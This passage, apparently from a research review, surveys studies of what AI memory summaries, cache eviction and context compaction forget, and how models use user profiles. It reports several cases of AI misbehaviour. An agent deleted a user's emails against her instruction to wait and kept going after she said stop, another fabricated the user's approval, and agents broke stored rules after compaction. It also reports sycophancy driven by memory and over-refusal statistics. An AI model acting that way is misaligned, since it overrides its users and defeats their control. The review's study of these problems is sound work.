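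The trained summaries also worked with eight models that were not used in training. On ELIX, they had an average win rate of 70.8%, against 63.1% for raw history and 55.8% for untrained summaries. Two of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, did better with the raw history, though with 200 questions per model this could be chance. On Roleplay, the trained summaries averaged only 52.6%, and with Claude 4 Sonnet they made answers worse. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may overstate how much a current model gains from a short summary.

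Other systems show the same mix of gains and limits. RLPF cut histories from 748 tokens to 200 on average and still improved prediction of the next book or place. For films, the full history did slightly better than the summaries, with 73.3% correct against 71.9%. In a two-week trial at LinkedIn, ranking with summaries instead of hand-made features raised job applications by 1.2%. Applications measure engagement, not whether people found better jobs.

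### Training the reader as well

In PLUS, the reader is a reward model trained alongside the writer, with updates alternating between the two. Training both made a large difference in an experiment where simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty. With readers and writers of 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 42% when only the writer was trained, 60% when only the reader was trained and 70% when both were. A reader given the user's true preference scored 69%, so the trained summaries contained about all the information the reader could use.

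The summaries fell further short of the true preferences when users cared about some combination of four qualities. Accuracy was 56% with no user information, 62% with PLUS, and 73% with the true preferences. Each history held only a few past choices, so some of the missing information may not have been in the histories at all.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether PLUS had learned to summarise people or had memorised types of user. They trained it on users who liked to talk about either cats or dogs, then tested it on users who liked rabbits or birds. PLUS was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for an untrained writer, 73% for past choices given as text and 45% for user vectors. The margin of error for both writers was about ten points, so training may have added less than the gap between them suggests. Much of the advantage probably comes from using words, since a reader can interpret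 "prefers rabbits" without having been trained on users who like rabbits.

Real people were harder to predict. PRISM contains conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Nam and colleagues used 1,000 of these participants for training. On new conversations with known users, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, against 59.8% for a model with no user information. For new users, PLUS and the other personalised reward models performed poorly. But when GPT-4o was given PLUS summaries of 308 new users, its answers beat its ordinary ones 72% to 28%. The judge was a reward model given each user's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality, so the result shows that the answers fitted users' stated tastes, but doesn't show that the users themselves liked them better.

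Training the summary writer and the assistant together can produce summaries that another model can't use well. When Chen and colleagues alternated between training a smaller writer and its assistant, the summaries grew to about 2,048 tokens. They worked for that assistant, but the win rate was only 17% with the original, untrained one.

### A child's summary without the child

Chen and colleagues print an example of a trained ELIX summary for each kind of user. One user's hidden description is "a child in elementary school". The summary specifies "child-centric language and simple definitions", basic examples and analogies, a young child's perspective, grammar and sentence structure, and an informal tone. It describes only how the answers should sound, without mentioning that the user is a child. The assistant followed it closely enough that its explanation of a thermostat sounds like a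 child talking.

The summary for a preteen in middle school starts with the same request for child-centric language and adds requests for basic examples and an informal tone. An adult preparing a lesson for six-year-olds might well choose the same answers as the child and get the same summary. An assistant could reasonably guess from it that the user is young. But if the user asks how much of a medicine to take, the assistant needs to know who will be taking it, and it can't tell that from the summary.

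The history contained only the child's choices between answers, never a description of the child, so training did not delete the child's age. Given the same choices, the untrained writer got the child's tastes backwards and reported a preference for "formal and structured language". Training on preferences therefore increased the information about a fact relevant to welfare here, because in ELIX a user's age and education largely determine which answers the user prefers. This link between background and preferences can also produce misleading summaries, as with the college student's, which, like the expert's, includes an instruction to acknowledge the user's expertise.

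In a less encouraging Roleplay example, the user is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer, and the question is how to improve his mental health. The trained summary starts "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics", and goes on to describe what an assistant can do, with nothing about the engineer. Chen and colleagues explain that when choices provide a weak signal, the drift penalty pulls the writer back towards the habits of an ordinary chatbot. So even when a summary has room to spare and the reward barely constrains it, the writer may fill it with boilerplate instead of facts about the user.

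The instructions for writing a summary may cause some facts to be left out before training has any effect. For PRISM, Nam and colleagues prompted the writer to summarise the user's preferences and not to focus on "the topics of specific conversations". This is sensible for predicting taste across topics, but a writer that followed it would probably leave out an allergy mentioned while planning a holiday. The PRISM summaries they print are about things like brevity, balance and the range of perspectives.

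LinkedIn's experiments suggest that the form of the reward also matters. One version rewarded the reader only for correctly predicting whether a member applied for a job. Another also rewarded confidence, and its summaries concentrated on recent applications and described certain jobs as an extremely good match. Arora and colleagues concluded that the writer was disregarding "subtler information" that had only a marginal effect on the reader's confidence.

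Coverage scores barely reflected this, at 80.1% for the confidence version and 80.7% for the other, because they counted how many sources of data a summary drew on, such as the member's profile or searches. A summary can mention something from every source and still omit an important fact. A developer who wants to know whether summaries retain allergies would have to check for them specifically.

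### Facts that training did not target

RLPF comes closest to such a check. Wu and colleagues trained a summarizer to help predict the next film that people would watch, then asked a model to infer each person's age range, gender and occupation from the summaries. They compared it with the untrained summarizer and with one rewarded according to a language model's rating of the summary's general quality.

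| Fact to predict | Untrained writer | Trained for general quality | Trained to predict the next film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age range | 27.4% | 34.1% | 24.6% |
| Gender | 72.3% | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| Occupation (within three guesses) | 14.6% | 13.0% | 16.2% |

Age became harder to predict from the summaries after training on the next film and easier after training for general quality. With 4,247 people in the test, these differences are larger than sampling error would normally produce, though another training run might give a different result. The gender figures are almost uninformative, because about 72% of the people in the full dataset are men and a model could do about as well by always guessing "male".

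This is mild evidence that training for one prediction can remove information about something else. But the histories listed only films and ratings, so age had to be inferred from taste, whereas a user states an allergy outright. Most of the other results also point the opposite way. Performance improved on 16 of the 19 combinations of task and dataset that weren't part of the training, including predictions of people's favourite genres and the city they visited most. Training on choices can clearly help a summary writer extract facts closely related to those choices.

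It can also make a summary worse for a closely related purpose. Wu and colleagues trained three writers on film histories, each for a different prediction, and measured the change from the untrained writer:

| Training target | Next film | Favourite genre | Rating of a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next film | +18.5% | +5.7% | +3.1% |
| Favourite genre | −7.4% | +24.6% | +1.8% |
| Rating of a film | −2.8% | +7.4% | +8.0% |

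Summaries trained to predict favourite genres became less useful for predicting the next film, even though both depend on the same person's taste in films. Predicting the next film was the broadest of the three targets and the only one that improved everything. Wu and colleagues therefore advise developers who want a general-purpose summary to choose a target that captures a lot about the user. This agrees with the theory, but a broader target drawn from film histories still does not train the writer to record an allergy.

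### Summaries that users can read and correct

Nam and colleagues propose letting people see their summaries and edit or remove parts, which is an advantage over user vectors. A college student whose summary describes her as an expert could correct it in seconds, and the engineer would see at once that his contains nothing about him.

The experiments didn't test whether people would do this, or how well. Correcting a false statement is easier than noticing a missing one. A user who reads "likes short, plain answers" will probably agree and move on, without noticing that the summary omits her allergy. The interface could ask whether anything about her health or long-term goals is missing, but then the fact would come from her answer and not from the training.

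Privacy, however, is a reason to leave some information out, and Nam and colleagues say that developers should consider removing sensitive information before training a writer for real users. A writer trained on the filtered data would never see a health condition, so it would get no practice in deciding when to keep one. Chen and colleagues observe that the POPI summaries they inspected mostly recorded styles and topics, which is reassuring for privacy, but add that "nothing in the objective enforces this".

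### A test that would settle the question

None of these four papers tested whether the summary kept a fact about welfare that a user had stated. An easy test would be to insert a remark into each of a set of existing histories, such as one about an allergy, a gambling problem or a plan to save for a degree. The recorded choices would stay the same, so they would be unrelated to the new facts. A second set of histories could include a few choices that the fact did affect, to find out how many it takes before the writer starts to keep it.

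The experiment would need to compare the preference-trained writer with an untrained writer held to the same length, as in POPI's control. Shortening a history loses facts with or without preference training, so comparing the summary with the full history wouldn't show that the training caused the loss. Ideally, the experiment would also include a writer trained in the same loop on shuffled choices. All the writers should receive the same instructions, since a prompt that asks only for preferences could by itself make them omit the allergy. Adding trivial remarks to the histories, such as the colour of the user's car, would help show whether the writers treat allergies differently from other facts that don't predict choices.

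A separate model would then read each summary and judge whether the user had the allergy. Its missed cases and false alarms would show how much of the fact remained, and asking a model with the full history the same questions would show how much there was to lose. Reliably detecting a fall in retention from 60% to 50% would require roughly 400 histories containing the fact for each writer, or fewer if every writer summarised the same ones. This is a small addition to POPI's main experiments, which used 20,000 training examples each. Training each system several times would be more expensive, but it is necessary because Chen and colleagues trained each system only once, and changing one setting almost quadrupled the length of their summaries.

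If the preference-trained writer mentioned allergies as often as the untrained one in summaries of the same length, the loss that the theory allows would matter little for written summaries of this kind. If it mentioned them less often, and the writer trained on shuffled choices showed no such drop, that would be direct evidence that learning to predict preferences makes the writer omit facts about welfare.

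## Tests of what shortened memory forgets

Researchers have run a version of this test on other kinds of shortened memory. They planted facts or instructions in long conversations, had a system shorten the conversations, and checked what was left. The compressors keep what seems useful for the current task, such as replying to the latest message or finishing a piece of code. The experiments test the broader claim that a summary sufficient for one target can lose information needed for another. They can't show what preference training does, because the compressors weren't trained on preferences.

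### How a model's cache loses facts

When a language model reads a token (a word or part of one), each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The model stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. To write the next token, the model computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the stored keys. The better a key matches the query, the more its value influences what the model writes.

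The cache grows with every token. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues at Duke University (2026) measured the cache of a model with 7 billion parameters. It reached 5.7 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, which they take to be about a month of use, while the model itself needs only 3.8 gigabytes in compact form. An assistant that runs on the user's own device, perhaps for privacy, soon has to delete part of the cache.

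An eviction policy is a rule for choosing what to delete. The simplest policies keep the latest tokens and a few from the very start. SnapKV keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention from a short window of recent text, and H2O adds up the attention each entry has received over the whole conversation. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists irrecoverable loss as the main risk of eviction. Past attention is also a poor guide to what a model will need. *CommitKV* (2026) replayed 60 sessions of AI agents and found that the agents later reused 28.2% of the parts of the cache that SnapKV's scores would have deleted.

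### The Duke allergy study

Zhu and colleagues built 100 conversations of thirty rounds each. The user asks for everyday things like reminders, weather forecasts and shopping lists, and mentions two important facts in passing, one in round 3 and one in round 16. A fact might be a drug allergy, a medication, a doctor's name, an emergency contact, a forbidden food or an appointment. An eviction policy then cuts the cache to 20% of its size. After that, the user asks a question that requires one of the facts.

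The table shows how often the model's reply contained the fact. In the last column, the policy could already see the question when it chose what to keep:

| Eviction policy | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|
| None (full cache) | 97% | 96% |
| SnapKV | 1% | 83% |
| Attention from a single position | 0% | 87% |
| H2O | 0% | 8.5% |
| Latest tokens and the first few | 0% | 5.5% |
| Least recently used deleted first | 0% | 9% |

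With the question hidden, none of the policies kept any of the cache entries that held the facts.

The last column shows why SnapKV had looked good in earlier tests. Those tests usually put the conversation and the final question into one prompt and then compressed it. A question about allergies draws attention to the remark about penicillin, so SnapKV keeps the remark. An assistant that compresses its memory days before the user asks a question can't use that question to decide what to keep.

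Some earlier work did hide the question. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) deleted cache entries before any question arrived, and describes this as a much more rigorous test. But a test with a hidden question is still unrealistic if the planted facts are conspicuous. When Zhu and colleagues used a standard set-up of emphatic facts in bland filler, H2O still recalled 17% of them. Among ordinary requests, a remark about an allergy received too little attention to be kept.

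### Whether a larger cache is the answer

Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the cache. They report the full results for H2O, which ranked the facts highest of the policies they compared when the question was hidden:

| Share of the cache kept | Blocks chosen by score | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 7 | 0% |
| 40% | 39 | 43% |
| 60% | 71 | 80% |
| 80% | 103 | 96.5% |

The middle column shows why this pattern occurs. A conversation fills about 161 blocks of eight tokens, so a 20% cache holds 32 blocks. The policy reserves about 25 of these for the first and latest tokens and chooses only about 7 by score. H2O ranked the blocks with the planted facts between 16th and 59th, so the policy drops all of them at 20%. It keeps them all at 80%, but the cache is then hardly compressed.

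The result at 20% is partly due to how short the conversations were. If the reserve stayed at 25 blocks in a conversation ten times as long, H2O could select about 18% of all blocks by score instead of 4%. It would then probably keep some, but not most, of a fact's blocks.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the budget, not the scoring method, causes the forgetting. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because the same 20% budget was enough when the policy could see the question. The cache had room for the allergy but, like the minimal summary in the betting example, held other things instead.

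Shi (2026) provides better evidence on this point in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*. On a standard set of long-text tasks, a model scored 96.5 with its full cache, but SnapKV scored 14.9 with 5% of the cache and the question hidden. When Shi chose the 5% using the correct questions and answers, the score was 93.5, compared with 94.7 for the full cache on the same tasks. This shows that even a very small cache can hold the answers if the policy keeps the right entries.

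Before any question arrives, Shi's own method has the model write questions that a reader might ask and answer them by quoting the text. The model also rereads selected passages. The method then keeps the cache entries that these steps used most. It scored 82.1 with a 5% cache, while an older method, in which the model rereads the entire text, scored 58.6.

This makes the loss look less inevitable than the Duke study does. But a passing remark about penicillin would still be kept only if it prompted one of the rehearsed questions or was in a passage that the model rereads. Shi didn't test personal facts of this kind, and on two of eight tasks that involved finding a planted detail, the method kept the answers no better than chance. When Zhu and colleagues had a model guess one question the user might ask, recall rose only to 9%, because the guesses followed recent topics.

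### What the assistant did without the fact

In 196 of 198 failures, the assistant asked the user to supply the fact again, and it never made up a different drug or contact. This is a fairly safe way to fail, provided the user knows the answer and replies. Zhu and colleagues warn that this behavior reflects the honesty of the model they tested and that the eviction policy does not guarantee it. It may also depend on the question. A missing fact is obvious when the user asks for it directly, but a model can fluently answer a question about sinus infections without knowing about the allergy.

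In another test, the same model extracted lasting facts from the conversation into a separate list, which the system put back into the prompt when the question arrived. This recovered the allergy in 51% of cases. The other cases failed because the model had never written the allergy down, so the difficulty had moved from retaining the fact to recognising that it was worth saving. This was a first attempt with a single untuned prompt, and a better prompt or a stronger model would probably improve the result.

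The study took its facts from templates, so they were tidier than real disclosures, which people may repeat or rephrase. The main model had 7 billion parameters, and the team tested two others, with 3 and 8 billion, only on the emphatic facts. The study left out policies that require training or an extra pass over the text. Its results don't apply directly to an assistant that rereads the full transcript after each question. It also included no trivial facts for comparison, so it doesn't show that eviction loses mentions of allergies more often than other passing remarks.

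### An agent that deleted emails without permission

Compaction, which replaces old turns with a written summary, can lose instructions as well as facts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she ordered it to stop, so she ran to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

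In a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) adds that Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, and that her real inbox was too large for the same safeguard to work. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page dates the incident to 23 February and attributes to Yue the explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. According to the database, the agent attempted to delete emails, but a speaker whom Ahmed quotes says it deleted the entire inbox.

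In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the agent's model summarised it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

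The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summarising prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, yet the instruction to wait remained in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it was present. These figures are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases.

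Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while it was already deleting. A summary can also change the agent's task. One described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

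No session continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the experiment can't rule out that the agent would have started deleting at that point anyway. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) addresses this problem with different tests. An agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then does a long stretch of other work, and finally gets a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models ever broke a rule when the full conversation was available. After compaction, they broke rules in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

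Chen also edited the summaries for one model. The model broke the rules in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations. However, the summaries were deliberately short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rules rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

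Compaction increased violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but increased violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, by only 6. Models often refuse to break the general norms even without a reminder. A user's penicillin allergy is more like the spending limit, because a model can learn about it only from the record.

### How many instructions survive

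To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues planted 15 instructions in long records of chats, tool use and online research. One was not to write the user's phone number into any file, and another was to use metric units. Each compactor reduced about 100,000 tokens to a few hundred, or twice that amount of text for a proprietary model, and a judge checked whether the instruction was still there.

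On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. The figure rises to about 23% without two cruder methods that don't use a language model to summarise and kept almost nothing. Results varied widely. With one summarising prompt, the proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% of instructions in the research records but under 7% in ordinary chats.

Retention was higher in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% in the tool-use records at 10,000 tokens. Labelling an instruction as important also raised retention, but never above 40% for the compactors tested this way. Explicitly telling two compactors to preserve lasting instructions raised retention in chats from 1% to 25% for one and from 3% to 38% for the other.

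The remedy that worked was to store lasting instructions in a separate list. A small language model checks each user message for instructions meant to last and adds any it finds to the list. The system attaches the list to the summary after each compaction. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the planted instructions.

Wang and colleagues then asked a model to choose between two responses, one of which followed the instruction. Pure guessing would score 50%:

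| Type of record | No instruction given | Full history | Summary | Summary plus list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 51.2% | 59.2% | 53.9% | 93.4% |
| Tool use | 46.1% | 65.1% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 49.1% | 70.7% | 53.7% | 96.3% |

The full history did better than the summary alone, but far worse than the summary with the list. Although the full history contained the instruction, the model often failed to apply it, probably because it was about 100,000 tokens back. Keeping everything therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right fact when it is needed.

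The list would probably omit a penicillin allergy, because the small model is prompted to ignore background facts that don't imply a constraint on the assistant's behaviour and to leave out anything uncertain. It would include "Never suggest penicillin to me", but might well omit "penicillin gives me hives". The planted instructions were also easy to recognise, since each began with "For the rest of this session". The 51% that Zhu and colleagues achieved is more relevant to facts mentioned in passing, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

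### How ordinary benchmarks hide the loss

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction often does little harm to agents' performance on long tasks, despite how much it loses. They gave agents jobs such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a computer program from scratch, and triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its conversation about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also barely changed across thresholds. However, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower on reproducing research papers when compaction was frequent, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38.

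Meanwhile, the summaries were losing rules. In the programming task, the agent may not copy the original program, use the internet or submit work that isn't its own. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth about two, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule omitted once rarely returns. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls this gradual loss "summarization drift" and expects it to remove rare but critical details.

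Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. The real constraints usually concerned the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues planted most of theirs in unrelated text, so the 17% probably exaggerates the loss in everyday use. But the losses were very uneven:

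| What the user specified | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to touch | 36.8% |

These percentages come from small counts. For example, the summaries lost 14 of 39 instructions about how to work and 6 of 96 about what to build. With a second judge model from another company, the broad pattern was the same, but the overall loss was somewhat higher.

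Benchmarks miss this pattern for two reasons. First, the agent's work is saved in files, so the agent can look up any of it that a summary omits, but a rule the user stated once in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. Second, benchmarks mostly score the finished product. An agent that forgets that it isn't allowed to use the internet loses no points, and it might even gain some by downloading the answer. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions accumulated. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule.

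Their evidence that lost constraints lead to violations is weak. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In the programming task, most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction.

Chen found a much larger effect because each of those tests ended with a request that would break the rule. In ordinary use, such a request may come late or never, and half of the lost constraints in the real sessions never came up again. A user might not ask about antibiotics for months, so an assistant could forget her allergy and still score well on any test that doesn't involve them.

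## Tests of what models do with information about the user

Leaving a user's allergy out of a summary matters only if the assistant would have made good use of it. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with and without information about the user, or by scoring the same answer for different users. Whether advice about health or money is safe often depends on this information. But it can also lead models to flatter users, bring up private matters unasked and, after some kinds of training, manipulate people.

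### Answers that are safe only for some users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe for Whom?* that how safe an answer is can depend heavily on who receives it. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into general questions about health and personal finance, six on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which revealed nothing about the person asking.

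People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients faced several risks at once, such as heavy debt, a chronic illness and isolation. Another model, o3, scored each answer both without any information about the user and with a client's profile. It estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be, considered the answer's safeguards, and gave a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

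Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With one, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell to about 4 and the score for financial advice stayed about the same. Scores for highly vulnerable clients dropped with all three models and in both fields.

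The models never saw the profiles, so this result doesn't show whether they would have used them. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts from two rankings of 14 kinds of fact. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the kinds by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they were to mention each one. With more facts in the question, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the judge's score without a profile.

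The choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because the two rankings were so similar. On health themes, their top five facts shared an average of 4.5. This overlap seems encouraging, although people may not disclose what they say they would. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret. The models may have failed to use the five facts in the question, or the danger may have come from the nine that the question left out. A fuller record would have helped only in the second case.

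A model's judgments of safety are uncertain, and Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate their model judge against experts, which would have required extensive training of clinicians and financial advisers. They trust the direction of the results more than the exact numbers. The judge might lower an answer's score just because it was given a list of someone's troubles. The scores for low-vulnerability clients show that a profile doesn't automatically lower the score, but the judge could still have scored answers too low when the profile was alarming.

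### Real health conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A model extracted lasting facts relevant to health from each person's earlier conversations, such as chronic conditions or money problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored the answers with and without these facts. This was possible for 5,657 conversations, and the table shows what share of them were high-risk, meaning a score of 3 or less:

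| Country | Without the user's profile | With the user's profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that seemed low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. The largest increase, of 26 to 30 percentage points, was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is fairly safe for most people but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

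Random errors by the judge can't explain these results. In India, about 18 in every 100 conversations became high-risk when the judge saw the profile, and only about 3 stopped being high-risk, while random errors would have moved similar numbers in both directions. But part of the increase could come from the judge becoming stricter whenever it reads about illness. Scoring the same answers with someone else's profile would show how much. The study measured only the judge's scores, not what happened to the users.

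In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the information ChatGPT needed to avoid harm. They conclude that ChatGPT used this context to personalise its tone and content but not its safety behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong for the older conversations, because the histories go back to December 2022 and ChatGPT had no memory across conversations until 2024. The overall figures therefore combine cases where ChatGPT ignored a fact with cases where it never received it.

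When the judge scored answers without a profile, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell for GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though there were few conversations with that model. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for the type of question and the country, but people may have used the newer models differently in other ways. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves became less safe, but it gives no reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

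### Models that see the profile

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests whether models act on information they are given about the user. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, matches 1,507 requests with user profiles that make the requests dangerous. For example, a user with depression asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take, or a pregnant user asks an agent to buy beer. The model sees the profile and passes only if it refuses. The 18 models tested refused 18.6% of these requests on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%.

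The benchmark also includes 429 pairs in which such a request comes from someone it wouldn't endanger, such as a healthy adult. In and colleagues use these to measure helpfulness, but comparing the refusal rates also shows whether the profile made any difference:

| Model | Refusals when the user was at risk | Refusals when the user was not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
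| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

On average, models refused almost equally often whether or not the request was dangerous for the user. Ten of the 18 refused more often when it wasn't. The two sets may contain different mixes of requests, so small differences in refusal rates mean little. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly used the profiles, and many of the other models apparently didn't. A summary that preserved every fact about welfare would have helped users of those models very little.

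All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low average is weak evidence about current ones. Refusal is also a crude standard. A model that warns a pregnant user about alcohol and leaves the decision to her fails the test, although many people would think it responded correctly. The test by In and colleagues also counts it as unsafe to help a user with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. A model that refused such requests would give users a good reason to hide their medical history.

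The PENGUIN benchmark, from *Personalized Safety in LLMs* by Wu, Sun and colleagues, scores the quality of answers instead of counting refusals. It has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, such as health, money and relationships. In one, a 23-year-old with anxiety asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered with and without a profile of up to ten facts, such as the user's age, job, mental health and history of self-harm. The profile raised the average score by 43%, from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, and every model improved.

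Not all of this increase represents harm avoided. The score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly fit its answer to circumstances it doesn't know about. Still, the result is good evidence that models can give more suitable advice when they know about the user.

The same team built an agent that asks the user for information before it answers. It raised scores by up to 32% with an average of 2.7 questions, so a few well-chosen facts can provide most of the benefit. Losing a fact is therefore less serious if the assistant notices that it needs to ask, as the compressed assistants that Zhu and colleagues tested usually did.

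### Stored memories that make answers worse

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models short lists of memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 tests, they checked for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. In 200 more, they checked for sycophancy, where a stored belief or self-image leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. A final 100 tests checked whether models used a memory when it was helpful. Lower failure rates are better:

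| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |

These rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered three times and failed if any of the three answers was bad. A failure rate of 53% therefore means that between 22% and 53% of single answers were bad, and a rate of 97.8% means that between 72% and 97.8% were. Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search program to find memories and questions that made models fail, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter these problems. Replacing the memories with ones from other tests cut the leakage failure rate by a factor of 2 to 12, which shows that the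 memories were largely responsible for the leakage.

Filtering memories by relevance reduced both their harm and their benefit. One filter passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. Its strictest setting reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but increased failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Such a filter might well exclude "Penicillin gives me hives" when the question is about a sinus infection, because seeing the connection requires some medical knowledge. Having a language model choose the memories instead reduced leakage to 31% and lost fewer helpful memories, but barely affected sycophancy.

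Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. Five models then gave personal advice with either no context, a participant's conversations or a memory profile made from them. A judge assessed how often the models flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The profile increased this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

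For the three models that became more sycophantic with a profile, the profile had a larger effect than the full conversations, so shortening a history doesn't necessarily make it safer. This may be because a profile concentrates the details most useful for pleasing someone, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Llama 4 Scout, by contrast, became 25% more sycophantic with the conversations but showed no significant change with the profile. It also became 15% more sycophantic with invented conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from having any conversation in the prompt. Tests of three popular memory systems in *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also suggest that such systems may increase sycophancy.

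An assistant that remembers a user can also bring up sensitive facts unasked. In one test from *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a quiet Saturday plan to feel like themselves again. An assistant that remembers the user's hobbies can suggest sketching or a bike ride, but it could also bring up the user's gender transition and support group, which the user hadn't mentioned in that conversation. Xu and colleagues rated how much personal history models brought up unasked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were near zero without memory, but rose to between 9 and 27 for GPT-5.4-mini and between 51 and 83 for the other three models when they had memory.

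Some users would welcome a reminder of their support group, and Xu and colleagues say their standard is deliberately conservative. Adding one sentence that told the models to be restrained changed their behavior considerably, so much of this problem may come from poor instructions about when to use a memory. Developers can fix those instructions without deleting the memory.

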